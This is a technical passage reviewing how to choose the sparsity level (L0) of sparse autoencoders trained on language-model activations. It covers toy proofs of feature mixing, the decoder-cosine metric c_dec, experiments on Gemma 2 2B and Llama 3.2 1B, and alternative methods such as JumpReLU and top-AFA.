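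Training started at the correct dictionary, but the SAE drifted away from it, so bad luck in training can't explain the error. The other four latents each gained a component of the first feature, positive when the correlation was positive and negative when it was negative.

The mixing got worse as L0 fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Below 1.7, where the SAE left out more than about 15% of the active features, the latents were too distorted to match with the features. Stronger correlations also caused more mixing, and features with zero correlation did not mix. The pattern was the same when the features overlapped slightly, as they would in superposition, but the overlap made the SAE more fragile, so the test had to use an L0 of 1.9.

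The larger experiment had 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations between them. Each was present on between 5% and about 35% of inputs, with a strength that varied around 1, and the true L0 was 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 15 million inputs at three sparsity levels:

| L0 | Latents after training |
|---|---|
| 5 | All mix several features, and those for common features are the worst |
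| 11 | Each matches one feature |
| 18 | Some mix features, but many are still correct |

When the L0 of the correct SAE from the middle row was lowered to 5 without retraining, its squared error was 4.88. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a lower error, 2.73, even though its latents were wrong.

The correct SAE's error of 4.88 is roughly what one would expect, because it keeps the strongest five features per input and leaves out an average of six. The omitted features are slightly weaker than average and add about 0.8 each to the error, or 4.8 in total. A mixed latent can supply parts of several features at once, so five of them can cover more of the eleven. Part of the gap might come from the correct SAE's decoder bias, which suited an L0 of 11, but choosing the best bias for an L0 of 5 would only lower the error to about 4.

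This is a serious problem for the sparsity-reconstruction plot, because at an L0 of 5 a training method that found the true features would rank below one that mixed them. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the SAEs that mixed features explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, though their latents barely resembled any feature.

Data with fifty perpendicular features is much simpler than a language model. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers larger and more realistic synthetic data, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes a version with 16,384 features that overlap, correlate and form hierarchies. On this data too, the SAEs that reconstructed best did not have the best features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active latents one at a time, had the lowest reconstruction error, while Matryoshka SAEs did best on the measures of feature quality.

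### Why too many active latents do less damage

When L0 is above the true value, the correct dictionary already reconstructs almost everything, so mixing can't improve on it. But many other dictionaries do equally well, so the loss doesn't favor the correct one.

Two features and two latents are enough to show this. Suppose L0 is 2, so both latents are active on every input, and let M be a matrix whose columns are any two independent directions in the plane of the features. If the code is z = M⁻¹(x − b), the decoder returns

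x̂ = Mz + b = x

which is exact for any M. The code must not contain negative values, but a suitable decoder bias b makes both values positive on every input. The two latents can therefore point almost anywhere.

Something similar could happen with 50 features. A latent for a feature that is present on 30% of inputs adds 0.3 to the average L0, and would add another 0.7 if it were always active. An L0 of 18 leaves room for seven extra active latents per input, so about ten latents could be always active and mix features freely while the other 40 stayed correct. This would explain why many latents stay correct at a high L0, but the experiment did not establish that it happens.

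JumpReLU SAEs partly avoid the problem because they don't have to use a fixed number of latents. On the same data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that a wide range of penalties λ gave an L0 close to 11. This makes sense when every feature has a strength of about 1, because dropping a feature that is present adds about 1 to the error, while adding an unnecessary latent doesn't reduce the error. Quite different penalties therefore lead to the same choice. The effect would be weaker if feature strengths varied more.

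It also matters whether training approaches the right L0 from above or below. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs whose L0 started at the wrong value and moved steadily to the right one, 11, over the first 25,000 steps. The SAEs that started too high ended with the correct features, while those that started too low remained partly mixed even after further training at 11. Many latents are already correct when L0 is too high, and lowering it removes the spare capacity that allowed the rest to mix. Starting too low turns every latent into a mixture, and training can then get stuck where no small change reduces the error. On this evidence, a researcher who is unsure of the right L0 should start too high and work down.

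### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove, in a case small enough to check by hand, that a low L0 favors latents that mix features. Two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, each have a strength of 1. Only f₁ is present on 40% of inputs, both are present on 40%, and neither is present on 20%. An average of 1.2 features are present per input, but the SAE may use only one of its two latents at a time.

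The SAE has no biases, and its encoder and decoder share the same unit-length directions. A latent's value is therefore the dot product of its direction with the activation. The squared error is the squared length of the activation minus the square of that value.

If the latents are f₁ and f₂:

1. When f₁ is alone, the first latent reconstructs it exactly, so the error is 0.
2. When both are present, the SAE captures one and misses the other, so the error is 1.
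3. The average loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4.

Now the second latent stays at f₂ and the first turns towards it, becoming (0.6f₁ + 0.4f₂)/√0.52. Dividing by √0.52 keeps its length at 1.

1. When f₁ is alone, the latent's value is 0.6/√0.52. The error is 1 − 0.36/0.52 = 0.308.
2. When both are present, the activation has a squared length of 2 and the latent's value is 1/√0.52. The error is 2 − 1/0.52 = 0.077.
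3. The average loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 = 0.154.

Mixing makes the first case slightly worse and the second much better, so the loss falls by more than half.

The best amount of mixing follows from the same calculation. If the first latent makes an angle θ with f₁, and P₁ and P₁₂ are the probabilities of f₁ alone and of both together, the loss is

P₁ sin²θ + P₁₂ (1 − sin 2θ)

which is lowest when tan 2θ = 2P₁₂/P₁. In the example, θ is about 32 degrees and the loss is 0.153, so the mixture above is close to the best. If the features occur together at all, the best angle is greater than zero.

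However, the proof keeps the second latent at f₂, where it does nothing because f₂ never occurs alone in this example. If both latents can move, one can be f₁ and the other (f₁ + f₂)/√2. The first then reconstructs f₁ alone and the second reconstructs the pair, with zero loss. So the separate latents are not the best solution, but neither is the mixture in the proof. The best solution uses the merged latent from the "red triangle" example, and because f₂ implies f₁ here, it is also a case of absorption.

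Two latents can't solve the problem perfectly if f₁ alone, f₂ alone and both together each occur on 25% of inputs. Separate latents have a loss of 0.25. The lowest possible loss is 0.096, which requires rotating one latent 32 degrees towards the other. Mixing is then the best solution even though the features are independent, since each is present on half the inputs whether or not the other is.

### The general theorem and the missing bias

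The second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features and any limit K on the number of active latents. Suppose that on some inputs latent i is active and feature j is present, but latent j is inactive because K other latents have larger values. Then the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so some small change to the dictionary reduces the error. The condition holds whenever an input has more than K features.

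To prove this, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tilt latent i slightly towards feature j, changing its direction from fᵢ to (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²). If mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features, the error in their plane depends on the input:

| Input, with latent i active | Error after the tilt |
|---|---|
| Feature j present, latent j inactive | (mⱼ − εmᵢ)² / (1 + ε²) |
| Feature j present, latent j active | ε²(mᵢ² + mⱼ²) / (1 + ε²) |
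| Feature j absent | ε²mᵢ² / (1 + ε²) |

For a small ε, the first row falls by about 2εmᵢmⱼ, while the other two rise only in proportion to ε². If ε is 0.01 and both strengths are 1, the gain on an input of the first kind is about 0.02 and the loss on one of the third kind is 0.0001. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers the average error. Its slope at ε = 0 is

−2 × P(A) × E[mᵢmⱼ | A]

where A is the event in the first row.

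The strengths are positive, so the slope is always negative and the theorem predicts positive mixing for any two features that meet the condition, including independent and anti-correlated ones. In the five-feature experiment, however, uncorrelated features didn't mix and anti-correlated features mixed negatively. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso remark that anti-correlation reverses the sign, but the formula can't produce this reversal because the average of a positive product is positive.

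A likely reason for the mismatch is that the trained SAEs had biases and the SAEs in the theorem do not. The calculation can be repeated with a decoder bias. If xⱼ is the strength of feature j in the input (zero if absent), bⱼ is the part of the bias along that feature, and zᵢ is the value of latent i, the slope becomes

−2 × E[zᵢ(xⱼ − bⱼ)], counting only inputs where latent i is active and latent j is not

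With no bias, this is the theorem's formula. But training will set bⱼ to the average of xⱼ over inputs where latent j is inactive, since that minimizes the error. The sign then depends on whether the missed feature is more common than usual when latent i is active.

Suppose feature j has a strength of 1 and is present on 10% of the inputs where latent j is inactive. The best bias is then 0.1. If the share is also 10% among those inputs where latent i is active, the slope is zero and the features don't mix. If it is 15%, a positive tilt lowers the error, and if it is 5%, a negative tilt does. This matches all three experimental results.

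For independent features, the slope is exactly zero only if latent j's chance of missing its feature doesn't depend on the other features. This holds for a BatchTopK SAE with a large batch because all inputs in the batch share one threshold. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents on each input, so latent j's chance of being active can depend on the other features, and some mixing could remain. This extension covers only small tilts away from the correct dictionary and is not part of the published proof.

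Once the bias is taken into account, the theorem implies that real SAEs should mix two rare features that are strongly correlated, but not two features that often occur together by chance. The practical conclusion is much the same if most features in a language model are correlated with some others, which seems likely.

### Dictionaries that are too narrow

Mixing can also happen because the SAE has too few latents in total, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso call feature hedging (*Feature Hedging*, 2025). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider mixing at low L0 a version of it. In both cases, the SAE can't represent every feature separately, and reconstructing several features badly gives a lower error than reconstructing one well.

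The simplest test used two perpendicular features and an SAE with a single latent. The first feature was present on 25% of inputs, and the second depended on it to varying degrees.

| f₂ present when f₁ is | f₂ present when f₁ is not | What the latent learned |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | f₁ only |
| 20% | 0% | f₁ plus about a quarter as much f₂ |
| 20% | 10% | f₁ plus some f₂, unless the L1 penalty was high |
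| 10% | 20% | f₁ minus some f₂ |

In the first row, the decoder bias learned f₂ with a strength of 0.2, which is how often the feature was present. This supports the bias explanation, because the bias absorbed the average amount of the missing feature, so mixing features in the latent had no benefit.

The second row agrees with the formula from the two-feature proof. In that row, f₁ occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with f₂ on 5%, so tan 2θ is 0.5 and the latent should contain 0.24 times as much f₂ as f₁. A stronger L1 penalty did not help here, because f₂ never occurs alone and mixing it into the latent doesn't make the latent active more often. It did help in the third row, where a mixed latent would also respond to f₂ alone. When Chanin and colleagues added a second latent in the third and fourth cases, the SAE recovered both features despite the correlation.

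They also looked for hedging in SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, then continued training both it and a copy with no new latents. If an old latent had contained part of a feature that now had its own latent, the old latent's direction should have shifted along the new latent's direction. They measured this shift and subtracted the amount expected along random directions.

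In Gemma 2 2B, hedging fell sharply as SAE width increased from 128 to 65,536 latents, but never reached zero. In one SAE, a new latent responded to style sheets linked in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction had responded to "rel", an attribute used mainly for such links. The two latents were therefore closely related, as expected from the toy model.

L0 had a much smaller effect on this measure than width did. BatchTopK SAEs showed somewhat more hedging at very low L0, but the difference was minor across L0 values from about 5 to 200. This is weaker evidence for the low-L0 problem than one might expect from the toy models. However, the test only detects features that the new latents take over, so it would miss mixing between features that already had their own latents.

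The inner dictionaries in Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption, but they are narrow and so encourage hedging. Hedging adds a positive component of the specific feature to a general latent's encoder, while absorption adds a negative one, so Chanin and colleagues tried giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three specific ones, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel. They no longer cancelled exactly when the specific features occurred at different rates, so one weight can't correct every latent in a language model.

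The correct L0 also depends on the SAE's width. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with only 25 latents on the data with 50 features. These SAEs did best at an L0 of about 7.6, the average number of the 25 most common features present in an input, though hedging still caused some mixing. A narrow SAE should therefore have a lower L0 than a wide one, at least until every feature has a latent. Choosing L0 by counting bits tends to favor the opposite, a higher L0 for narrower SAEs.

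### When a sparse code is unique

If an activation is a sum of a few known directions, a different set of equally few directions can sometimes give the same sum. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003), which long predates SAEs, gives conditions that rule this out. The review *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) includes short proofs.

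One condition that guarantees a unique sparsest code uses the dictionary's spark, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. A code with fewer than spark/2 nonzero values is sparser than any other code for the same activation. If two different codes decode to the same activation, their difference decodes to zero, so it must have at least as many nonzero values as the spark. The two codes together must have at least that many, so if one has fewer than spark/2, the other has more.

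Computing the spark of a large dictionary is impractical, so Bruckstein and colleagues also give a condition based on the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. A code is unique if its number of nonzero values is less than

½ × (1 + 1/μ)

The pentagon of features from the toy model of superposition has a spark of 3 and a coherence of 0.81. With these values, the spark and coherence conditions each guarantee a unique decomposition only when one feature is active. This fits the earlier example, in which two features together gave the same activation as a third.

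For the GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents and 768 dimensions, the coherence can't be lower than 0.036. The coherence condition therefore guarantees uniqueness for at most 14 active latents, far below the SAE's L0 of 65. The spark condition could allow up to 384. Whether the true limit is closer to 14 or 384 depends on the actual dictionary. The coherence condition is very conservative because a single pair of similar latents, such as two produced by feature splitting, sets the limit for all of them. If one pair has a cosine of 0.5, the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent.

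These results limit how many features can be present before their identities become ambiguous. They assume that the code reconstructs the activation exactly. An SAE with an L0 below the true value can't reconstruct it exactly, so the theorems don't apply to that SAE and don't imply that a lower L0 is safer. They also assume that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it.

*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) gives general conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest codes is unique and changes little when the data are noisy. Some of the original directions can be recovered even if the assumed dictionary is too large. These results are encouraging for SAEs, but they describe the best possible dictionary, which SAE training may not find. Training at a fixed L0 also minimises error rather than finding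 the sparsest codes, and the toy experiments show that minimising error can favour the wrong directions.

### Detail spread over many directions

A sparse code can lose information even with a perfect dictionary. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, examined text in which a model works through a problem step by step. Such text often contains stock words like "wait", but the same reasoning can take many forms. They model its activation as

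h = av₁ + bg

where v₁ is the direction of the stock word and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, all perpendicular. The variation has the same expected total size however many directions share it.

If these directions are the dictionary, the L1 penalty's shrinkage of λ/2 leaves most of the stock word, which is one large value, but can wipe out the variation, which consists of many small ones. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of its squared size that survives is at most

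√(2/π) × exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.2, the stock word's value falls only from 1 to 0.9. The share of the variation that survives is at most 48% when the variation covers 100 directions, 5% when it covers 400, and less than 0.01% when it covers 1,600. A weaker penalty keeps more of the variation but needs many more active latents. With 400 directions, keeping about 42% would take a λ of 0.05 and roughly 250 active latents.

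The paper proves a similar result for TopK. It presents its model, which leaves out SAE training, as motivation for its experiments, not as a description of how language models reason. The model also departs from the usual assumption behind SAEs, because its variation is too dense for a short list of features to describe. If real reasoning is similarly dense, lowering L0 will remove it first.

For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, Ma and colleagues took the 100 latents that best distinguished reasoning from other text. For 45% to 90% of these latents, inserting a few of their most strongly activating words into ordinary text was enough to activate them. Ma and colleagues then used a language model to write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining latents, and none met their strict definition of a reasoning feature. The latents evidently responded to wording more than reasoning.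 But the experiments did not vary L0, so they don't show that sparsity was the cause, and Ma and colleagues allow that reasoning could be spread over many latents.

### What depends on features being directions

The toy models of mixing and both theorems assume that each feature is a single direction and that an activation is the sum of the features present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso study only this case, though they note research that found some concepts arranged in circles inside language models. They argue that SAEs fail even without such complications, and the toy results support this.

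The assumption matters more for the idea of a correct L0. Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle, like the hour hand of a clock. Four latents pointing up, down, left and right can reconstruct any time of day exactly, usually with two active at once. Twelve latents, one for each hour, can approximate it with only one active and an error of at most 7%. There is then no true L0, because the number of active latents depends on the dictionary and the error a researcher will accept.

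Even if all features are directions, researchers can't compare a sparse autoencoder's latents with a language model's true features, as the toy experiments do, because those features are unknown. They have to rely on indirect signs of mixing, such as how similar the decoder directions are to one another.

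## Estimating the right sparsity from the trained dictionary

Mixing can be detected without knowing the true features. If many latents contain a piece of the same feature, their decoder directions become more similar. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured this similarity with a metric called decoder cosine similarity, or c_dec. They proposed training SAEs at a range of L0 values and finding the L0 at which c_dec is lowest.

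### How mixing raises c_dec

For an SAE with D latents, whose decoder directions are w₁ to w_D,

c_dec = 2 / (D(D − 1)) × Σ |cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)|, over all pairs with i < j

There are D(D − 1)/2 pairs, so this is the mean absolute cosine between two latents' directions. Calculating it requires only the decoder, without text or labels.

The justification is a short proof. Suppose each latent has its own feature fᵢ and has also picked up an amount γᵢ of a shared feature g, where all the features are perpendicular and have length 1:

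wᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²) fᵢ + γᵢ g

Two such directions overlap only in their g parts, so their cosine is γᵢγⱼ. Without mixing, every cosine is zero. If at least two latents contain some of g, c_dec is above zero.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", since the two rarely occur together. For example, that latent could have γ = −0.2, while latents for "magic" and "boarding school" could mix in "Harry Potter" positively, with γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.4.

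| Pair of latents | Cosine |
|---|---|
| "Magic" and "boarding school" | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| "Magic" and "French poetry" | 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.10 |
| "Boarding school" and "French poetry" | 0.4 × (−0.2) = −0.08 |

The mean of the absolute values, c_dec, is 0.127. Without the absolute values it would be 0.007, because the positive and negative cosines would nearly cancel. If "Harry Potter" also had its own latent, that latent's cosines with the other three would be 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2, and c_dec would rise to 0.247.

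In a real dictionary, c_dec is above zero even without mixing, because thousands of directions in a smaller space have to overlap. Random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent also contained the same feature with γ = 0.1, c_dec would rise only to about 0.019, which would be easy to miss. With γ = 0.2 it would reach 0.040. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect mixing to stand out against the random overlap, but by this estimate it does so only when it is fairly strong and affects much of the dictionary. If 20 latents shared one absorbed feature, they would account for only 190 of the 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 latents, so c_dec would not visibly change.

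A dictionary can also have a low c_dec and still be wrong. The axes of a network's neurons are perpendicular, so their c_dec is zero, but neurons are often polysemantic. In the degenerate solutions at high L0, two latents could point almost anywhere in the plane of two features, so they could be perpendicular even if each is an even mixture of both features. The proof covers latents that share a piece of one feature, so we need experiments to tell whether c_dec rises when L0 is too high.

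### Tests with a known answer

On the synthetic data with 50 features, the average c_dec over five training runs at each setting was lowest at the true L0 of 11. For JumpReLU SAEs, c_dec was also lowest at that L0.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the test harder in two ways. First, they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, so that each overlapped slightly with many others. c_dec was still lowest at roughly the true L0. Then they went back to the original data and calculated c_dec for the SAEs with only 25 latents. It was lowest at an L0 of about 7.6, which is also where those SAEs did best.

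The shift from 11 to 7.6 came from changing only the width of the SAE, with the data held fixed. SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than the model has features, so the minimum of c_dec estimates the best L0 for a particular dictionary, not how many features the model uses at once.

These data are still far simpler than a language model's activations. *SynthSAEBench*, by the same two researchers, would allow a more demanding test. Its data place 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present in each sample. Because its standard SAE has only 4,096 latents, the best L0 for it should be somewhat below 34, and can be calculated from the data.

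### Sweeps on Gemma and Llama

For the main test on language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens per SAE and three training runs per L0. They also scored the SAEs on more than 100 sparse-probing tasks, which test whether a classifier that sees only a few latents can detect a labelled concept. c_dec doesn't use the labels, so agreement between the two measures is evidence that c_dec tracks something useful. They also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU, using a further set of SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens from layer 12 of Gemma.

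| Model and layer | SAE type | How c_dec changes with L0 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Clear minimum, as on synthetic data |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | High at low L0, then a long, nearly flat stretch that contains the minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Minimum near 200 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Minimum near 250 to 300, with only a small rise above it |

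In the two main sweeps, the c_dec curve bends at an L0 of around 200 and climbs steeply below that. Probing scores were highest at the bend, and the same seemed to hold at layer 12.

There is good evidence that an L0 well below the bend is harmful, since two unrelated measures get worse together in both models. The evidence for the exact value is weaker. The synthetic data suggested looking for the lowest point, but at layer 5 of Gemma the lowest point lies somewhere in the flat stretch, and the bend matches the probing scores instead. The rule of using the bend therefore comes partly from the same sweeps that support it. A stricter test would fix the rule in advance and apply it to a new model. Two people might also place the bend of a shallow curve at quite different values.

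Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge most of this. They describe c_dec as better at ruling out a wrong L0, especially one that is too low, than at finding the best one. It does not fully agree with probing results, particularly at high L0. They recommend combining it with practical tests where those exist, and think it is most useful where there are no labelled tasks, such as with SAEs for models of biology or chemistry.

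They also tested only two small models, and only a few layers because sweeping every layer would have taken too much compute. They expect other layers to behave similarly and their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK, which they did not test separately. The lack of tests on larger models is a bigger limitation, because those models' activations are longer and may contain more features at once, so there is no reason to assume the figure of 200 applies to them.

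Researchers can use c_dec to choose an L0 at a fixed width, which they can't do with the five-step MDL procedure, because c_dec doesn't need SAEs with equal errors. However, it requires training a whole series of SAEs, and it probably leads to a different L0 than counting bits does. At a width of 32,768, with 7-bit values and no bits for order, a code with 200 active latents takes about 2,400 more bits than one with 40. For Gemma's 2,304 numbers per activation, using the longer code reduces the total number of bits only if the error falls to less than a quarter. In Anthropic's residual-stream SAEs, raising L0 from 33 to 82 cut the error by little more than a third. If Gemma's curve is similar, counting bits will lead to a much sparser SAE than using c_dec.

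### Most public SAEs are sparser than this

From these results, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated that the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is around 200 to 250. They compared this with the public SAEs listed both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a library for training and loading SAEs. Of those with a reported L0, most had an L0 below 100, so they concluded that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse.

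The comparison doesn't fully support the conclusion, because the survey pools SAEs for different models, layers and widths, while the figure of 200 to 250 comes from one layer and one width. An L0 of 60 could be correct for a narrow SAE on a small model. The conclusion is much better supported for SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, and it is hard to see why larger models would need fewer active latents.

Researchers still train very sparse SAEs on the same layer. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) used BatchTopK SAEs with k = 20 and 16,384 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. These SAEs are half as wide as those in the sweep, which might lower the best L0 somewhat, but their k is only a tenth of the recommended value.

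Luo and colleagues also found that after a latent has been active, the model's activations stay more aligned with its direction for some time, and that adding a contribution from the latents active on earlier tokens reduces the error on later ones. They take this as a sign that the information persists across the text. The result could be partly due to sparsity, since a limit of 20 active latents may switch off some whose features are still present. Repeating the measurement with k = 200 would show how much of the error reduction remains.

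### Too high for some latents and too low for others

Even one dictionary may not have a single best L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also checked the BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 by taking the dot product of many activations with every latent's decoder direction, whether or not the latent was active. If a latent represents one concept, its dot products should be near zero on most tokens, because most tokens don't involve that concept. A latent that mixes many concepts responds a little to each of them, positively or negatively, so its values spread out.

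At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the values were widely spread. At 200 they formed a narrow peak around zero. At 750 the peak was narrower still, but a separate hump of values appeared above 10.

They suspect that some latents were cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200 while others were worse, which would make 750 too high for some latents and 200 too low for others. The plot pools all the latents, so it can't show which ones are in the hump. These are plausibly latents that are active on almost every token, since an SAE with too high an L0 has room for them. Their directions would then line up with the average activation and give a large positive value nearly everywhere.

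BatchTopK is prone to this because all its latents share one threshold. Suppose one feature has a strength of about 2 when present, and interference gives its latent a value of up to 0.5 when it is absent. Another feature has a strength of about 20, with interference of up to 5. Separate thresholds of 1 and 10 would distinguish presence from absence for both features. No shared threshold can do this, because any threshold below 5 sometimes switches the second latent on by mistake, and any threshold above 2 misses the first feature. Lowering k raises the shared threshold, but no value of k works for both features.

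Such rules assume that the larger a latent's value, the more it matters. Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, calls this assumption the monotonic importance heuristic. TopK and BatchTopK rely on it when they compare values across latents, so they discard weak activations that matter a lot in context.

### Thresholds for each latent

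JumpReLU doesn't compare latents with each other, because each latent has its own threshold. At layer 12 of Gemma, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs were about equally bad at low L0. At high L0, c_dec rose much less for JumpReLU than for BatchTopK, and JumpReLU's probing scores were much better. Setting L0 too high therefore does less harm with JumpReLU.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found some evidence that individual thresholds are the reason. The thresholds in their JumpReLU SAEs became more varied as L0 rose, as expected if each was settling near its own best value. Oddly, the average threshold also rose with L0, though a higher threshold alone makes a latent active less often. They suggest that this rise offset an increase in the encoder's constants. In the BatchTopK SAEs, the shared threshold was much higher, and it fell as L0 rose.

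JumpReLU's thresholds are also trained along with the other weights, whereas BatchTopK's single threshold receives no training signal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a version of JumpReLU from Anthropic in which the signal also passes through the thresholds to the rest of the SAE. The comparison doesn't show whether JumpReLU does better because it has many thresholds or because it trains them. Testing an SAE with one shared, trained threshold would separate the two explanations.

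Anthropic's version also has a different penalty from the simple count of active latents described earlier. For each latent it charges

λ × tanh(4 × value × length of the latent's direction)

With a direction of length 1, a value of 1 adds a penalty of almost exactly λ, a value of 0.5 adds 0.96λ, and a value of 0.1 adds 0.38λ. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the clearly active latents, with faint ones adding less.

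This recipe gave nearly the true L0 over a wide range of λ on the synthetic data. If the same happened in language models, a researcher could try several penalties and pick the L0 that seems to stay about the same as the penalty changes, without using c_dec. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that something similar explains JumpReLU's good results at high L0, but a language model's features probably vary far more in strength than the synthetic ones, which would weaken the effect.

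### Adjusting L0 during training

Training a separate SAE for every candidate L0 is expensive, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to find the minimum of c_dec in a single run. Their controller works on a BatchTopK SAE, whose L0 can be changed at any time:

1. Start with an L0 that is clearly too high.
2. Change L0 slightly and train for 100 steps.
3. Average c_dec over the last 10 steps and divide its change by the change in L0. This estimates the slope of c_dec.
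4. Adjust the slope by 10% of its size, to favour a lower L0 where the curve is flat and noisy.
5. Pass the result to Adam, a standard optimiser, which chooses the next L0. Then repeat from step 2.

The printed formula for step 4 subtracts the 10%, which makes the slope smaller. An optimiser minimising c_dec lowers L0 when the slope is positive, so a smaller slope would push L0 up. The stated purpose requires adding the 10%, and anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the formula against the code.

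The controller worked very well on synthetic data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The main difficulty is that c_dec is almost flat just above the right L0, so its slope there is small compared with the noise. The directions also take many steps to respond to a new L0, so the controller acts on old information and can easily overshoot. If L0 falls too low, the SAE may keep its mixed latents even after L0 goes back up. Instead of choosing a single L0, users currently have to set the starting L0, the optimiser's learning rate, the 10% setting, and the smallest and largest allowed changes in L0, all of which had a big effect on the result.

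*SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that adjusts the penalty of an L1 or JumpReLU SAE during training until L0 reaches a target. This is easier than estimating the right L0, because the researcher has to supply the target.

### Matching the length of the activation

An SAE could set the number of active latents separately for each token instead of aiming for one average. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, derive a stopping rule from Pythagoras' theorem. If an activation x is a weighted sum of perpendicular directions of length 1, its squared length is the sum of the squared weights, so the code z, which holds those weights, is exactly as long as x. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the two lengths should be nearly equal. Their top-AFA (approximate feature activation) SAE therefore adds latents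 from largest to smallest and stops where the length of z is closest to that of x.

If an activation has length 5 and its largest latent values are 4, 2.5, 1.6 and 1, the code's length is 4.72 after two latents, 4.98 after three and 5.08 after four, so the SAE keeps three. If the latent values are all 2.2, the code's length is 4.92 after five latents and 5.39 after six, so the SAE keeps five. An activation made of many weak parts gets more latents than one with a single dominant part.

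The paper proves limits on how far the two lengths can differ. If ε is the largest absolute cosine between any two latents' directions, then

‖x‖² / (1 + ε(D − 1)) ≤ ‖z‖² ≤ ‖x‖² / (1 − ε(D − 1))

where the upper limit holds only if ε(D − 1) is less than 1. At realistic sizes it isn't. Lee and colleagues trained SAEs with 12,288 latents on GPT-2's 768 dimensions, where ε can't be below 0.035. That makes ε(D − 1) at least 429, so the theorem guarantees only that ‖z‖² is at least some small fraction of ‖x‖², at best 1/430.

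The lengths may still match well in practice, because positive and negative overlaps tend to cancel. But the overlaps won't cancel when latents with similar directions are active together. Two latents with a cosine of 0.5 and values of 1 give an activation with a squared length of 3, while the squared length of the code is 2. The rule would then add more latents to make up the difference.

The method works well only with an extra term in the loss, the squared difference between the two lengths. That term has a weight that must be chosen, although Lee and colleagues present the method as removing the need to tune k. The table gives some of their results for layer 6 of GPT-2.

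| Method | Setting | L0 | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.026 |
| TopK | k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.0002 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.132 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.029 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.0002 |
| Top-AFA | weight 1/16 | 2,344 | 0.0002 |

L0 depends heavily on the weight, and it also varies by layer. A weight of 1/128 gave an L0 of 315 at layer 6 and 1,534 at layer 7. The recommended weight of 1/32 comes from common practice for a different loss term, and Lee and colleagues say they don't know why other values do worse.

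At the recommended weight, L0 is about 2,000 to 2,100 in all three layers tested. That is more than twice the number of dimensions, well past the point where reconstruction becomes trivial. TopK reached about the same error at half the L0. At an L0 of 315, which is low enough for sparsity to be meaningful, top-AFA had five times the error of TopK at 256. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also say that the method leads to a much higher L0 than most people consider practical.

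Matching lengths also shares a weakness with c_dec, because a dictionary can pass both tests while only reproducing the raw activation. One such dictionary has two latents for each of GPT-2's 768 neurons, one for positive values and one for negative values. The code for any activation then has exactly the right length and no error, with up to 768 latents active, and c_dec is below 0.001.

### Sharing out a fixed total

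Ayonrinde, first author on the MDL proposal, treats sparsity as a fixed total number of active latents to distribute across the tokens in a batch. Ayonrinde's Mutual Choice SAE distributes them in essentially the same way as BatchTopK, which Bussmann and colleagues developed at the same time.

The Feature Choice SAE shares out places among latents. Each latent is active on a set number of tokens, those where its value is highest, and a token can end up with many latents or few. Giving every latent the same number worked badly. It worked much better to follow a pattern that Ayonrinde found in existing SAEs, where a latent's frequency depends on its rank i, from most to least common:

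frequency ∝ 1 / (i + 6.8)

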